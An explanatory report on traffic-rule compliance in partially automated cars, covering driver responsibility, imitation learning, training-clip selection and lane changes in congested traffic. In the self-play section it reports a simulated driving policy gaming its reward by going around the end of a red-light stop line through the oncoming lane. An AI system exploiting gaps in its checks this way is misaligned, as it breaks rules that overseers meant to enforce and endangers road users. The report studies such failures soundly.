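# Traffic-rule compliance and driver supervision in partially automated cars

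## Partially automated driving, traffic rules and the driver's duty

Partially automated cars steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects the car's mistakes. That person remains the driver throughout. Carmakers first sold these systems for motorways, where they mostly had to stay in a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. Some now also work on city streets, which have traffic lights, turn-only lanes and painted lines. Software that learned to drive largely from recordings of people may obey or break the traffic rules there.

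The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the car only warns the driver or helps briefly, as automatic emergency braking does. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under limited conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. Level 4 needs no one to take over within its limits, and Level 5 has no such limits. The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the words "you drive, you monitor" below that division and "system drives" above it.

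### Level 2 as a division of duties

SAE International assigns a driving automation level based on the roles the design gives the person and the system, not on how good the software is. The level stays the same whether or not either performs its role. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer features at several levels.

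Very capable software can therefore be Level 2. Tesla makes this point in *Article 39*, its dossier supporting European approval of FSD (Supervised), a system for city streets and highways that it earlier sold as FSD Beta. The dossier divides driving into motion control, meaning steering and speed, and noticing and responding to objects and events. A Level 2 system does the first and some of the second, and the driver must complete the second by supervising and stepping in. However well the software handles a busy junction, it remains Level 2 as long as its design requires that supervision.

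In its *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened a federal investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, NHTSA describes the Level 2 driver as fully responsible at all times, including for complying with traffic laws. European rules are similar. The Hungarian motoring site Vezess (2026) reported in *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* that new United Nations provisions let Level 2 cars begin lane changes and overtaking themselves, but that the driver still bears the consequences if such a manoeuvre breaks a rule. Marketing names like "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" do not change the driver's responsibility.

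Carmakers have commercial reasons to put their best software in systems that leave the driver responsible. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that the manufacturer becomes liable at Level 3. The Level 3 systems that BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold in Germany cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved motorways. BMW is withdrawing its system from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. According to Huang's *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (2026), the industry is now building Level 2 systems that mimic Level 3 performance.

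A proposal on the blog Safe Autonomy objects to this arrangement. It calls for legislators to regulate Level 2 systems that handle intersections in the same way as Level 3, because both all but guarantee complacent drivers who react slowly. The objection has force, since giving drivers a duty by definition does not make them able to perform it. Level 2 drivers also cannot count on being asked to take over, because the system may make an error that it does not detect, called a *silent failure*, and so give no warning.

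### What the systems do on a trip

Tesla's system has the widest reach and the most public evidence. Version 15 reached its first US customers on 21 November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), and it still requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual describes how a trip works. Before first use, the driver watches a video and passes a short quiz. To start a trip, the driver enters a destination and touches a start button while the car is in Park. The car selects Drive or Reverse, pulls out, follows the route, stops for lights and stop signs, drives through roundabouts, takes exits and parks at the end if it finds a suitable space. It changes lanes and makes turns without asking for confirmation. The indicator stalk may not cancel these *system-initiated manoeuvres* once they are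 under way; the driver has to use the steering wheel or another control.

Any such input is an *intervention*. An intervention that ends the automation is a *takeover*, after which the person drives unaided. A driver takes over by pressing the brake, turning the wheel with some force or pressing a button on the wheel. Pressing the accelerator speeds up the car but leaves the system on, and Tesla warns that while the pedal is down the car may not respond to traffic controls or brake for obstacles. A driver who presses the accelerator because the car is slow to move can therefore help cause a violation.

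The manual also contains an awkward instruction that drivers must never predict where the car will stop or continue at an intersection or road marking, and must decide for themselves whether it should. Taken literally, this means the driver must work out the correct action at every junction, compare it with what the car is starting to do, and intervene if the two differ. This is different from driving and arguably harder, because the driver learns what the car will do only as it does it or, at best, from the planned path on the screen.

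General Motors' Super Cruise has a much narrower job. It allows hands-free driving on roads that GM has already mapped with lidar (laser scanning), and GM (2026) counted nearly 750,000 equipped vehicles across 23 North American models in April. The driver must still watch the road, though the Associated Press's *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026) reports that GM plans a version without this duty for 2028. Banks Autos' *The Ease of a Hands-Free Drive*, a GM dealer's page, says that Super Cruise is not designed for city streets, stop signs or traffic lights. If that is right, the system has few chances to run a red light, but it can still cross a lane line it should not. How lane changes start varies by market. For the European launch in mid-December, InsideEVs' *Cadillac Is Bringing GM’s Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe* says that only the driver can start a lane change,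 by using the indicator, whereas Chevrolet's *Super Cruise* page for American buyers lists both automatic and driver-triggered lane changes.

Ford's BlueCruise is also a hands-free highway system. In China, Xpeng, Li Auto and the brands that use Huawei's software sell systems for city streets, though S&P Global notes that the country prohibits hands-free driving. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Китай събира обществено мнение за нов национален стандарт*, 2026), China's industry ministry has drafted a mandatory Level 2 standard, planned for January 2027, that stresses keeping drivers engaged. Other carmakers license driving software from other companies. Nissan has signed with Wayve, a London company, and Mercedes-Benz works with the chipmaker Nvidia.

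### Written rules and learned driving

All of these cars have a *driving policy*, the part of the software that turns what the car detects into a path and a speed. The two broad ways to build one lead to different kinds of mistakes.

In a modular system, separate programs run in sequence, each using the results of the one before. The first finds and labels vehicles, signals and lane lines in the sensor data. The second predicts where other road users will go. The third, the planner, compares possible paths, and engineers can write traffic rules into it. If a line is labelled solid, the planner can discard every path that crosses it, or penalise those paths so heavily that it chooses one only to avoid something worse. When the car breaks the rule, engineers can look for the fault. For example, the first program may have labelled a worn solid line as broken, the map may have been out of date,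 or the planner may have had no exception for a lane blocked by a lorry.

An end-to-end system replaces most of this pipeline with one trained network, or with a chain of networks trained together, that maps camera images to a planned path. It need not have a variable that records whether a line on the road is solid. If the car stays behind solid lines, it does so because that behaviour was common in the driving it learned from. Tesla describes FSD this way in its European dossier, saying that the network imitates good human driving and that respect for traffic rules and signals is among the properties that emerge from the imitation. The company adds that its planning is a continuous, probabilistic optimisation and so does not fit regulations written as fixed rules, in particular UN Regulation 171, under which Europe approves Level 2 systems.

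Tesla makes that argument in a request for exemptions from the regulation, so it has an interest in the conclusion. A network without internal rules can still operate within external limits, and FSD has some. The car's maximum speed depends on the speed limit it detects and on an offset that the driver chooses. Navigation is also only partly learned. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), version 15 learns the start and end of the route from the fleet's preferences, and later releases are due to do the same for the rest. The term "end-to-end" therefore reasonably describes how the car chooses its path but only loosely describes the whole product.

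### The rules at issue

Four kinds of rule matter most here. Traffic signals and signs require a driver to stop, yield or stay out. Speed limits set a maximum speed. Drivers in turn-only lanes must turn. Lane markings govern sideways movement and are the least uniform of the four.

In the United States, the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) sets the pattern for road markings. White lines separate traffic going the same way, and yellow lines separate opposing traffic. The table gives the main meanings from the manual's chapter on markings, *Part 3 Markings* (Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), 2023).

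| Marking | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Broken white | Between lanes in the same direction | Permits crossing with care |
| Single solid white | Between lanes in the same direction | Discourages crossing |
| Double solid white | Between lanes in the same direction | Prohibits crossing |
| Dotted white (short dashes) | Beside a lane that will soon end, exit or turn | Warns that the lane's function changes ahead |
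| Broken yellow beside solid yellow | Centre of a two-way road | Permits passing only from the broken side |
| Double solid yellow | Centre of a two-way road | Prohibits passing in both directions |

The FHWA recommends a solid white line between a turn-only lane and the through lane close to the intersection. Where a through lane becomes a turn lane, dotted markings should start far enough before the solid line that drivers who do not want to turn can leave the lane before they reach the queue of waiting cars. The layout assumes a certain queue length, and in heavy traffic the queue may extend back beyond the dotted markings.

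The single solid white line causes the most trouble because its legal force varies by place. The US federal manual, the MUTCD, specifies the marking but leaves the law on crossing it to the states. MUTCD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which the FHWA wrote for an earlier edition, explains that drivers sometimes need to cross such a line, for instance to reach the shoulder in an emergency, but that some states may prohibit crossing it in specific circumstances. Both TxDOT, the Texas transport department, and the Maryland State Highway Administration (2011) define a solid line as one that "discourages or prohibits crossing", depending on the application. German road traffic regulations forbid drivers to cross a continuous lane line even partly. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, to which most European countries belong, also prohibits crossing a continuous line.

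Crossing the same road marking can be bad practice in one country and an offence in another. A planner with written rules needs a different setting for each place, while a network trained mostly on American driving has to learn the difference from examples. Tesla's manual asks drivers in newly added countries to be "extra attentive and overly cautious" while the system adapts.

### Illegal, dangerous, and a crash

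A *violation* is a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic law, whether or not anyone is in danger. For example, a car that drifts over a solid line on an empty German motorway commits a violation, though it threatens nobody. A car that crosses a broken line just ahead of a fast motorcycle may kill the rider even though it obeys the marking. Some US states also ban any unsafe lane change, regardless of the markings, so danger can itself make a manoeuvre illegal. A car can also be in a crash without any fault in its driving, such as when it is hit from behind while waiting properly at a red light.

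Tesla has asked European authorities to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. To support the request, it examined 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car was over the limit, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This may be relevant to whether the speeding is safe, but it does not make it legal.

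Evidence about one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it listed 58 incidents, including cars running red lights, entering opposing lanes and driving straight from turn-only lanes. Fourteen involved a crash or fire, and none involved a death. These figures don't give a violation rate for the roughly 2.9 million cars under investigation, because a harmless violation is counted only if someone reports it.

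Crash statistics don't measure how often the software breaks traffic rules. Tesla claims about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with about 660,000 for the average US driver and 2 million for Teslas driven manually with the safety features on. Nobody has independently audited these figures. Even if they are accurate, they measure the software and the supervising driver together, and Tesla credits part of the result in its dossier to the driver's ability to take over. A car could start to run a red light every week and still have no collisions if its driver always braked.

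Suppose that a car using such a system is in a slow queue, in a lane that must exit, while the lane to its left moves freely. A single solid white line separates the lanes, and crossing it here is an offence. The driving policy produces a path to the left, and the violation occurs once a wheel crosses the line. The driver monitoring system, which estimates from a cabin camera or other sensors whether the driver is attentive, has no basis for an alert if the driver is looking ahead. The policy gives no warning either, because it treats its own path as correct. Preventing the violation is then left to the driver, who has to see the line, notice that the car is moving towards it, know the local rule and turn the wheel back within the *time budget*, the interval between the first cue and the crossing. NHTSA's investigation centred on whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

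## How a driving policy picks up or misses traffic rules in training

Engineers train most end-to-end driving policies by *imitation learning*, which means recording people driving and training a network to reproduce what they did. Whether the policy crosses a solid line therefore depends on whether the recorded drivers did, and on which recordings the engineers kept.

### The imitation objective

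Training starts from a large set of recorded situations, each pairing the car's sensor data at some moment with what the human driver did next. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives its network half a second of front-camera video, the car's recent motion and its route. The network must predict the path the human drove over the next five seconds.

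In the simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, the network assigns a probability to each action the driver might have taken. Training then adjusts the network to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. The usual loss is the average negative log-probability of the human's action:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded situations, sᵢ is one of them, aᵢ is what the human did in it, and π is the probability the network gave that action. If the network gave the human's action a probability of 0.9, the situation adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gave 0.03, the situation adds about 3.5. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the sum.

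No term in this formula represents a traffic rule. The loss falls when the network gives more probability to what the recorded driver did, whether that driver stayed behind a solid line or cut across it. Suppose that in a given kind of situation drivers cross the line a fraction p of the time, and the network predicts a crossing with probability q. The average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. A perfectly trained policy therefore predicts violations at the human rate. It can also learn to stop at red lights without any rule about them, because nearly everyone in the recordings stops.

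Many systems predict a path instead of choosing from a list of actions, and training penalises the squared distance between that path and the human's. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes how a small deviation can take the car out of its lane but add little to the penalty, because the path remains close to the human's. In an invented example, the human drives with the left wheels 20 cm inside a solid line. A predicted path 30 cm further left crosses the line but gets the same penalty as one 30 cm further right, which keeps the car legal.

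Averaging errors over all situations also gives rare moments little weight. In the Qualcomm data, hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from rest about 2.8%, so errors in those frames barely change the average. Sudhakar and colleagues add that a recorded path does not identify the light or stop line that governed it. They tried to address both problems by giving braking and pulling-away examples more weight and by training the network to also report the colour of the light and the position of the stop line.

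The repair helped only a little. It reduced the share of eligible frames in which the predicted path crossed the stop line at a red light from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The network's reports of the light's colour agreed with the reference labels about 94% of the time, so a network can evidently encode that a light is red without its planned path depending much on it. The half-point gain may be noise, because the study reports no margins of error and tested predictions against recordings rather than in a moving car. The 7.3% is still informative because the human drivers had stayed behind the line in all of those frames, so the policy had missed the rule rather than copied a bad habit.

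### A worked example at a solid line

The following figures are invented. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 passes along a solid line near a motorway exit, and drivers cross the line in 3% of them. In 200 of the passes, the driver is about to miss the exit and a gap opens in the exit lane. Sixty percent of those drivers cross the line.

A trained policy can choose each action either by sampling, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, or by always taking the most likely one.

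| Situation | Passes | Human crossings | Crossings if the policy samples | Crossings if it takes the most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to miss the exit, gap open | 200 | 120 | About 120 | 200 |
| All other passes | 9,800 | 180 | About 180 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | About 300 | 200 |

The sampling policy crosses at the human rate everywhere. The other policy never crosses in ordinary driving but always crosses when it is about to miss the exit. Its overall rate is 2%, compared with 3% for human drivers, so counting violations per mile would show an improvement. But a commuter who takes that exit every evening in heavy traffic might see the same violation day after day.

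The example assumes that the network can tell the two situations apart. If it had no information about the route or the gap, it would predict a 3% chance of crossing everywhere, and the policy that takes the most likely action would never cross. A network that uses context better is more likely to break the rule here, because it has learned when people break it.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy that samples its actions during training and takes the most likely one during evaluation. Tesla's public description of its planning does not make clear which method its cars use.

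### The right action for the wrong reason

A policy can predict recorded drivers accurately and still rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn when to brake. One gets an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same image with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light and the braking almost always occur together, so the first network can achieve a low loss by braking when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has braked. The second network can't use the light, so it has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead.

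Wang and colleagues compared two driving policies in the realistic city of a video game. The policies had the same architecture, but only one had access to the car's own recent path. That policy predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove much worse, covering little more than half the distance the other did, with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, but the other measures also showed worse driving. Low error on recordings is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned why people drive as they do.

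A car's own past motion is a common source of this confusion. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) discusses the "inertia problem", in which a stopped car tends to stay stopped. In recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later, so the network can predict well by continuing whatever the car was doing. Waymo's *Learning to drive beyond pure imitation* (2018) describes one remedy, randomly hiding the past motion during training so that the network has to respond to its surroundings.

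The same mechanism could lead a network to copy the car ahead instead of learning a traffic rule, although de Haan and colleagues did not test this. At most red lights, a driver following another car brakes behind it, so the brake lights ahead predict the driver's action about as well as the signal does. A network that had learned to copy the car ahead would behave correctly at nearly every junction and run a red light only when that car did. In a slow queue, it might also follow a car across a solid line.

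More recordings of ordinary traffic would do little to correct such a policy, because the two cues agree in almost all of them. Training needs cases where they conflict, such as a driver who stops at the red light after the car ahead has gone through. To find such cases, de Haan and colleagues train one network to drive on many subsets of its inputs, identify the situations in which the subsets lead to different actions, and ask an expert what to do there. When no expert is available, they let the different versions drive and compare the results.

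### Drift into unfamiliar situations

During training, every situation the network sees comes from a human's drive, however badly the network did on the previous one. On the road, the network's own output determines what its cameras record next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, describes how small errors carry the car into states that the expert never demonstrated, where further errors can compound. Researchers call this covariate shift.

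Waymo trained a model on the equivalent of about 60 days of expert driving, and it learned to respond properly to stop signs and traffic lights. The model drove smoothly as long as the situation stayed close to the training data. Rule-following learned this way is limited to roughly the kinds of situations in the recordings.

Drift can also cause a violation that no recorded driver would have committed. Careful drivers rarely travel with their wheels at the very edge of a solid line, and most of the drivers who appear there in recordings are halfway through crossing it. If a policy reaches the same position through a slight steering error, the closest examples in its training data show drivers completing a lane change, so it will most likely do the same. To learn to correct the error, it would need examples of drivers who wandered towards a line and steered back, but *DriveZero* notes that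 such recoveries are rare in driving logs. Each logged scene also contains only one outcome, even where several would have been acceptable.

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists three structural limits of imitation: drift, the scarcity of rare but critical events, and poor demonstrations. Engineers can reduce the last problem by choosing what the network learns from.

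### Which clips count as good driving

Leaving clips out changes the rates that the policy learns, even if the drivers and the loss stay the same. In the invented example, 120 of 200 drivers (60%) crossed the line to reach the exit, and the other 80 stayed in their lane and missed it. If reviewers remove three-quarters of the clips with crossings, the crossing rate falls to 27%, and a policy that takes the most likely action stops crossing. If the reviewers care more about smooth progress and instead remove half the clips in which the driver missed the exit, the rate rises to 75%.

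Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, describes a livestream in which Musk showed a new version of Tesla's software and said it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that according to Tesla's data only 0.5% of people come to a complete stop. A policy that faithfully imitated those drivers would roll through almost every stop sign. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted, but at one intersection on the drive the car slowed and rolled over the painted line without stopping.

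Tesla's standard for good clips was broader than legality. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in which Tesla's Dhaval Shroff says the company used human driving only when the person had "handled a situation well". The project had analysed 10 million frames of customers' video by early 2023. Human labelers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Such a driver is smooth, considerate and mostly law-abiding, but a passenger in a hurry might also give five stars for catching the exit.

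InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises Business Insider's 2024 interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled video. Tesla allegedly told some of them to disregard signs that banned right turns on red or U-turns. One former worker understood the aim to be a car that drove as a human would, and not like "a robot that's just following the rules". These accounts of past instructions do not establish how the cars later behaved at such signs. If they are accurate, though, Tesla was deliberately removing some rules from the training signal, in addition to any lapses the recorded drivers contributed.

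Reuters interviewed nine former labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer for a report published in May 2026. Five labelers said clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated it as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode, and another recalled a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Four former employees said managers often launched new labeling projects in response to news reports or social media posts. Work on railway crossings, for example, followed coverage of Teslas that failed to stop at them.

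Reuters did not see the videos, labelers saw only the clips assigned to them, and Tesla did not answer the agency's detailed questions. Speeding is also hard to trace to imitation alone, because the speed offset drivers can choose and modes like Mad Max are design decisions. But if the account of priorities is right, offences that rarely make the news will tend to stay as common as they are in the company's data. Crossing a solid white line to reach an exit, for example, gets much less coverage than stopping on a railway line.

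Tesla claims that respect for traffic rules emerges from imitating good driving. As evidence, it reports a pass rate above 99% in more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test was an encounter with something like a traffic light or a crosswalk. Tesla chose the routes and ran the tests itself, and a pass rate just above 99% could still mean as many as 2,300 failures.

The claim that a policy learns traffic rules from recordings of human driving is credible for rules that nearly everyone obeys. Given how the training loss is calculated, a policy should learn to stop at red lights from ordinary recordings, and Waymo saw something similar in 2018. The claim is much weaker for rules that people routinely break. The best evidence against it is Tesla's own account that complete stops at stop signs did not emerge from human driving and that the company had to train the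 policy to make them. Not crossing a solid white line beside a full exit lane is probably another rule that a policy won't pick up from human driving alone.

### Learning from interventions

Recordings of human driving contain few of the mistakes that a policy makes. One remedy is to let the policy drive and collect corrections from a person. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, describes the standard method, DAgger. The policy drives, an expert labels every point it reached with the right action, and the engineers add these labels to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the length of the drive, whereas with plain imitation it grows with the square of the length.

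DAgger is awkward to use in a car because the expert has to label every state, including many that no sensible driver would enter, without controlling the car. This leads to delayed labels and overcorrection. A variant called HG-DAgger (for "human-gated") lets the expert watch and take over only when necessary, then trains on the stretch that the human drove. Drivers of Level 2 cars supervise in nearly the same way. If the car starts to cross a solid line and the driver steers back, the recording shows a recovery from the kind of position that ordinary driving data lacks.

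Spencer and colleagues argue that this teaches a policy to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, also uses the periods when the expert does not intervene. It sorts each drive into the policy's actions well before a takeover, which it treats as good enough, the policy's actions just before the takeover, which it treats as bad, and the human's actions, which it imitates. The network learns a score Q for every action in every situation, where lower is better, and picks the action with the lowest score. For a good-enough action the loss is max(0, Q − B), where B is a fixed threshold, so training pushes Q below B. For a bad action the loss is max(0, B − Q), which pushes Q above B. A further term penalises the network whenever the human's action has a higher Q than an alternative. In driving tests, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few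 hundred samples, about one minute of human control.

An expert who does not intervene has, in the authors' words, "implicitly labeled those actions as good enough". If a car trained this way crosses a solid line and its driver does nothing, training treats the crossing as good enough and lowers the cost assigned to it. If the driver takes over several seconds later, the stretch marked as bad may begin after the crossing, in which case the violation still counts as acceptable. Under HG-DAgger, an ignored violation adds no label, so training neither approves nor corrects it.

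The method assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the policy does something unacceptable. This is reasonable for an attentive researcher beside a test track, but a car owner may not take over because they didn't notice the line, don't know the local rule or are glad to have made the exit. Drivers also tend to step in less as they get used to a system, for reasons covered in a later section.

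Driver takeovers don't always correct a traffic violation, either. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a Porsche study, cites earlier research on everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary and adjusted the system to the driver's wishes. Porsche's function learns from such takeovers by changing its speed on stretches of road where a driver consistently intervenes. If a driver accelerated past the limit in the same 30 km/h zone every morning, such a function would learn to speed there unless something else capped its speed. A company that wants to learn the law from interventions must first separate those that correct violations from those that express a driver's preferences.

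How far Tesla does this is unclear. Labelers told Reuters they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians. They also said that screens in their office showed the miles driven between interventions. Reuters does not describe how such clips enter training. Miles between interventions has the same weakness as a training signal, because the score improves when the driver lets a violation pass.

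### Learning without human drivers

*Reinforcement learning* does not need demonstrations. The policy tries actions, usually in simulation, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to a higher numerical reward. In self-play, the same policy also drives the other cars, so their driving improves as it learns. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used this approach at the University of Tartu and then checked which traffic rules the policy had learned without human driving data.

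The simulation used a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles, ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus, in an area 200 metres square for 20 to 40 seconds, among parked vehicles and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. The policy received the positions of nearby objects and road features instead of camera images, and chose its steering and acceleration ten times a second. It earned reward for reaching points along its route, keeping near the middle of the lane, pointing the right way and moving. It lost reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line of a red light. It earned no reward for giving way, either at stop lines or to pedestrians. Most of these rewards varied in size between vehicles, so that the traffic included careless drivers. Over eight to ten days on one processor, the version later tested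 on traffic rules accumulated 57 years of simulated driving.

The policy learned almost completely to turn from the correct lane. In 128 constructed scenarios where a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes first in all but one. Before right turns it usually did so almost at once, but its timing before left turns was less reassuring, as it changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn. At 50 km/h that is 14 to 42 metres away, where a real approach may well have a solid line between lanes. The policy could not have accounted for one, because its inputs described lanes by their centre lines and did not include the type of marking between them.

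The policy did not learn any recognisable rule of priority. In 63 scenarios, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one of them from a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scenario. Cars that all run the same policy can avoid collisions without such a rule, but a human driver on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait.

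At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at the kerb. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and passed in front in 15%. The study's 85% yielding rate combines the first two outcomes. Only collisions reduced the policy's reward at crosswalks. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision, but many traffic codes require more than that.

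The policy also exploited a gap in how the simulator detected red-light violations. The simulator deducted reward when a car touched the stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Of the 110 red-light violations inspected on a separate benchmark, about 16% involved the car going around the end of the line through the oncoming lane. Researchers call this reward hacking. A policy trained by imitation would be unlikely to do it, since hardly any human drivers do.

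These failures may not be typical of self-play. Gigaflow, an earlier and roughly ten times larger system, ran almost no red lights on the same benchmarks, although Sisask and colleagues believe its reward for traffic lights was very similar. *TerraTransfer* (2026), which trains a policy by self-play and then transfers it to camera images, reports that the policy has yet to learn complex right-of-way rules because the simulator does not fully support junctions with signals.

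A policy trained by imitation therefore misses rules that people ignore, while one trained by self-play misses rules that neither the reward nor the other cars enforce, such as making a complete stop at an empty junction. The Tartu researchers suggest adding more specific rewards or some human driving data. A reward for giving way at a stop line is difficult to write, however, because they have not yet found a general procedure for deciding whether a car has yielded.

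## Lane markings in congested traffic

In light traffic, a car that needs an exit can usually change lanes while the line is still broken, so even a driving policy that ignores solid lines seldom crosses one. Changing lanes in time is harder in a queue, where the car sees less of the markings and gets fewer chances to move over. It also loses more time waiting for a chance, and crossing a solid line looks fairly harmless.

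### Vehicles hide the markings

The closer the car ahead is, the more of the lane line it hides from a camera. In this illustrative example, a camera sits in the middle of the windscreen of a car in a lane 3.5 m wide. The car ahead is 7 m in front of the camera, 1.8 m wide and taller than the camera. The middle of the lane is 1.75 m from the left lane line and 0.9 m from the left rear corner of the car ahead. The line of sight past that corner meets the lane line at 7 × 1.75 / 0.9, or about 13.6 m, and the car ahead hides the line beyond that point. If the car ahead were 30 m away, the camera could see the line for about 58 m.

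At 10 km/h, a car relying on this camera alone would detect that a broken line was turning solid only 4.9 seconds before reaching that point, the time it takes to travel 13.6 m. Lane arrows are even harder to see because they are in the middle of the lane, where the car ahead hides all but the nearest few metres, and cars in the next lane hide the arrows there.

Tesla says FSD uses eight cameras with a 360-degree view, so it can probably still see the line beside the car. Seeing that line helps the car judge whether it may cross now, but not how much broken line is left. Memory could help, since the car may have seen an arrow before traffic covered it. But the Qualcomm network described in the previous section receives only half a second of video, in which a car at 10 km/h moves 1.4 m. A map could also supply the missing markings, as long as the road hasn't been repainted since the map was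 made.

When the lane markings are hidden, the other cars are the best remaining clue to where the lanes go. The driving system is then more likely to learn to copy them as a shortcut during training, and copying becomes more harmful when the car ahead crosses a solid line.

### Late lane choice

A navigation route specifies which exit to take, but the car or its driver must still decide when to enter the exit lane. On an empty road, moving over 300 m before the exit may be early enough. If the queue for the exit is 400 m long, a car that waits until 300 m has already passed the back of the queue and must merge into the middle of it.

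Many drivers also choose their lane late. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on the Impact of Overtaking Lane-Changing Behaviour*, used a drone to film a 120 m stretch of expressway in Nanjing where vehicles move between the main road and a parallel auxiliary road. During one morning rush hour, 1,555 vehicles on the main road had to change lanes to leave it. Of these, 440 (28%) entered the stretch one lane further away than necessary, overtook slower vehicles and then moved across in two steps. They made 88.7% of their final lane changes in the last 48 m of the stretch, which takes about five seconds to cover at 32 km/h, the average speed of the lane they were leaving.

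These drivers changed lanes where the markings allowed it, and they may have helped the traffic. Most vehicles that arrived in the correct lane changed early, which crowded the first part of the stretch and left the rest underused. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, late changers raised average speeds in the outermost main-road lane by up to 48% when traffic was heavy and they made up 35% to 70% of the relevant vehicles. A reviewer choosing training clips for smooth, efficient driving might therefore keep many clips of late changers. From these clips, a policy could learn to delay the lane change without learning how people then get into the other lane.

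The self-play policy from Tartu also changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, so imitation isn't the only cause of this behavior. InsideEVs' *‘Constantly’: Woman Says Her Tesla Always Cuts Off People* quotes an owner whose Tesla "stays in the furthest lane from where it needs to be" and then changes at the last minute. Other owners in the same discussion disagreed, and those with software version 12 or 14 often said their cars rarely made abrupt moves. InsideEVs adds that Tesla does not publish detailed notes on how each update changes lane selection. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the navigation instruction came too late or the driving policy was slow to follow it.

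### The chance of finding a gap

How much an early start matters can be worked out with another illustrative example. A queue for an exit moves at 10 km/h, and a car in the next lane slows to the same speed while it looks for a way in. Usable gaps appear at random, one every 40 seconds on average, and the car takes the first one. The chance that no gap appears in T seconds is then

P(no gap) = e^(−T/40)

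The time available is the distance to the start of the solid line divided by the car's speed, which is 2.78 m/s.

| Where the car starts looking | Time available | Chance of finding no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 m before the solid line, when the camera first sees it | 4.9 s | 88% |
| 100 m before | 36 s | 41% |
| 300 m before | 108 s | 7% |
| 500 m before | 180 s | 1% |

A car that reaches the solid line without finding a gap can miss the exit, stop and block traffic, or cross the line. Missing the exit is legal, and Work Truck's *Safety Tip* (2017) recommends it to drivers who can't get over safely. If the car stops, it will wait another 40 seconds on average, because the gaps are random and the time already spent looking does not bring the next one any closer. About 5% of the time, the wait exceeds two minutes, with traffic building up behind.

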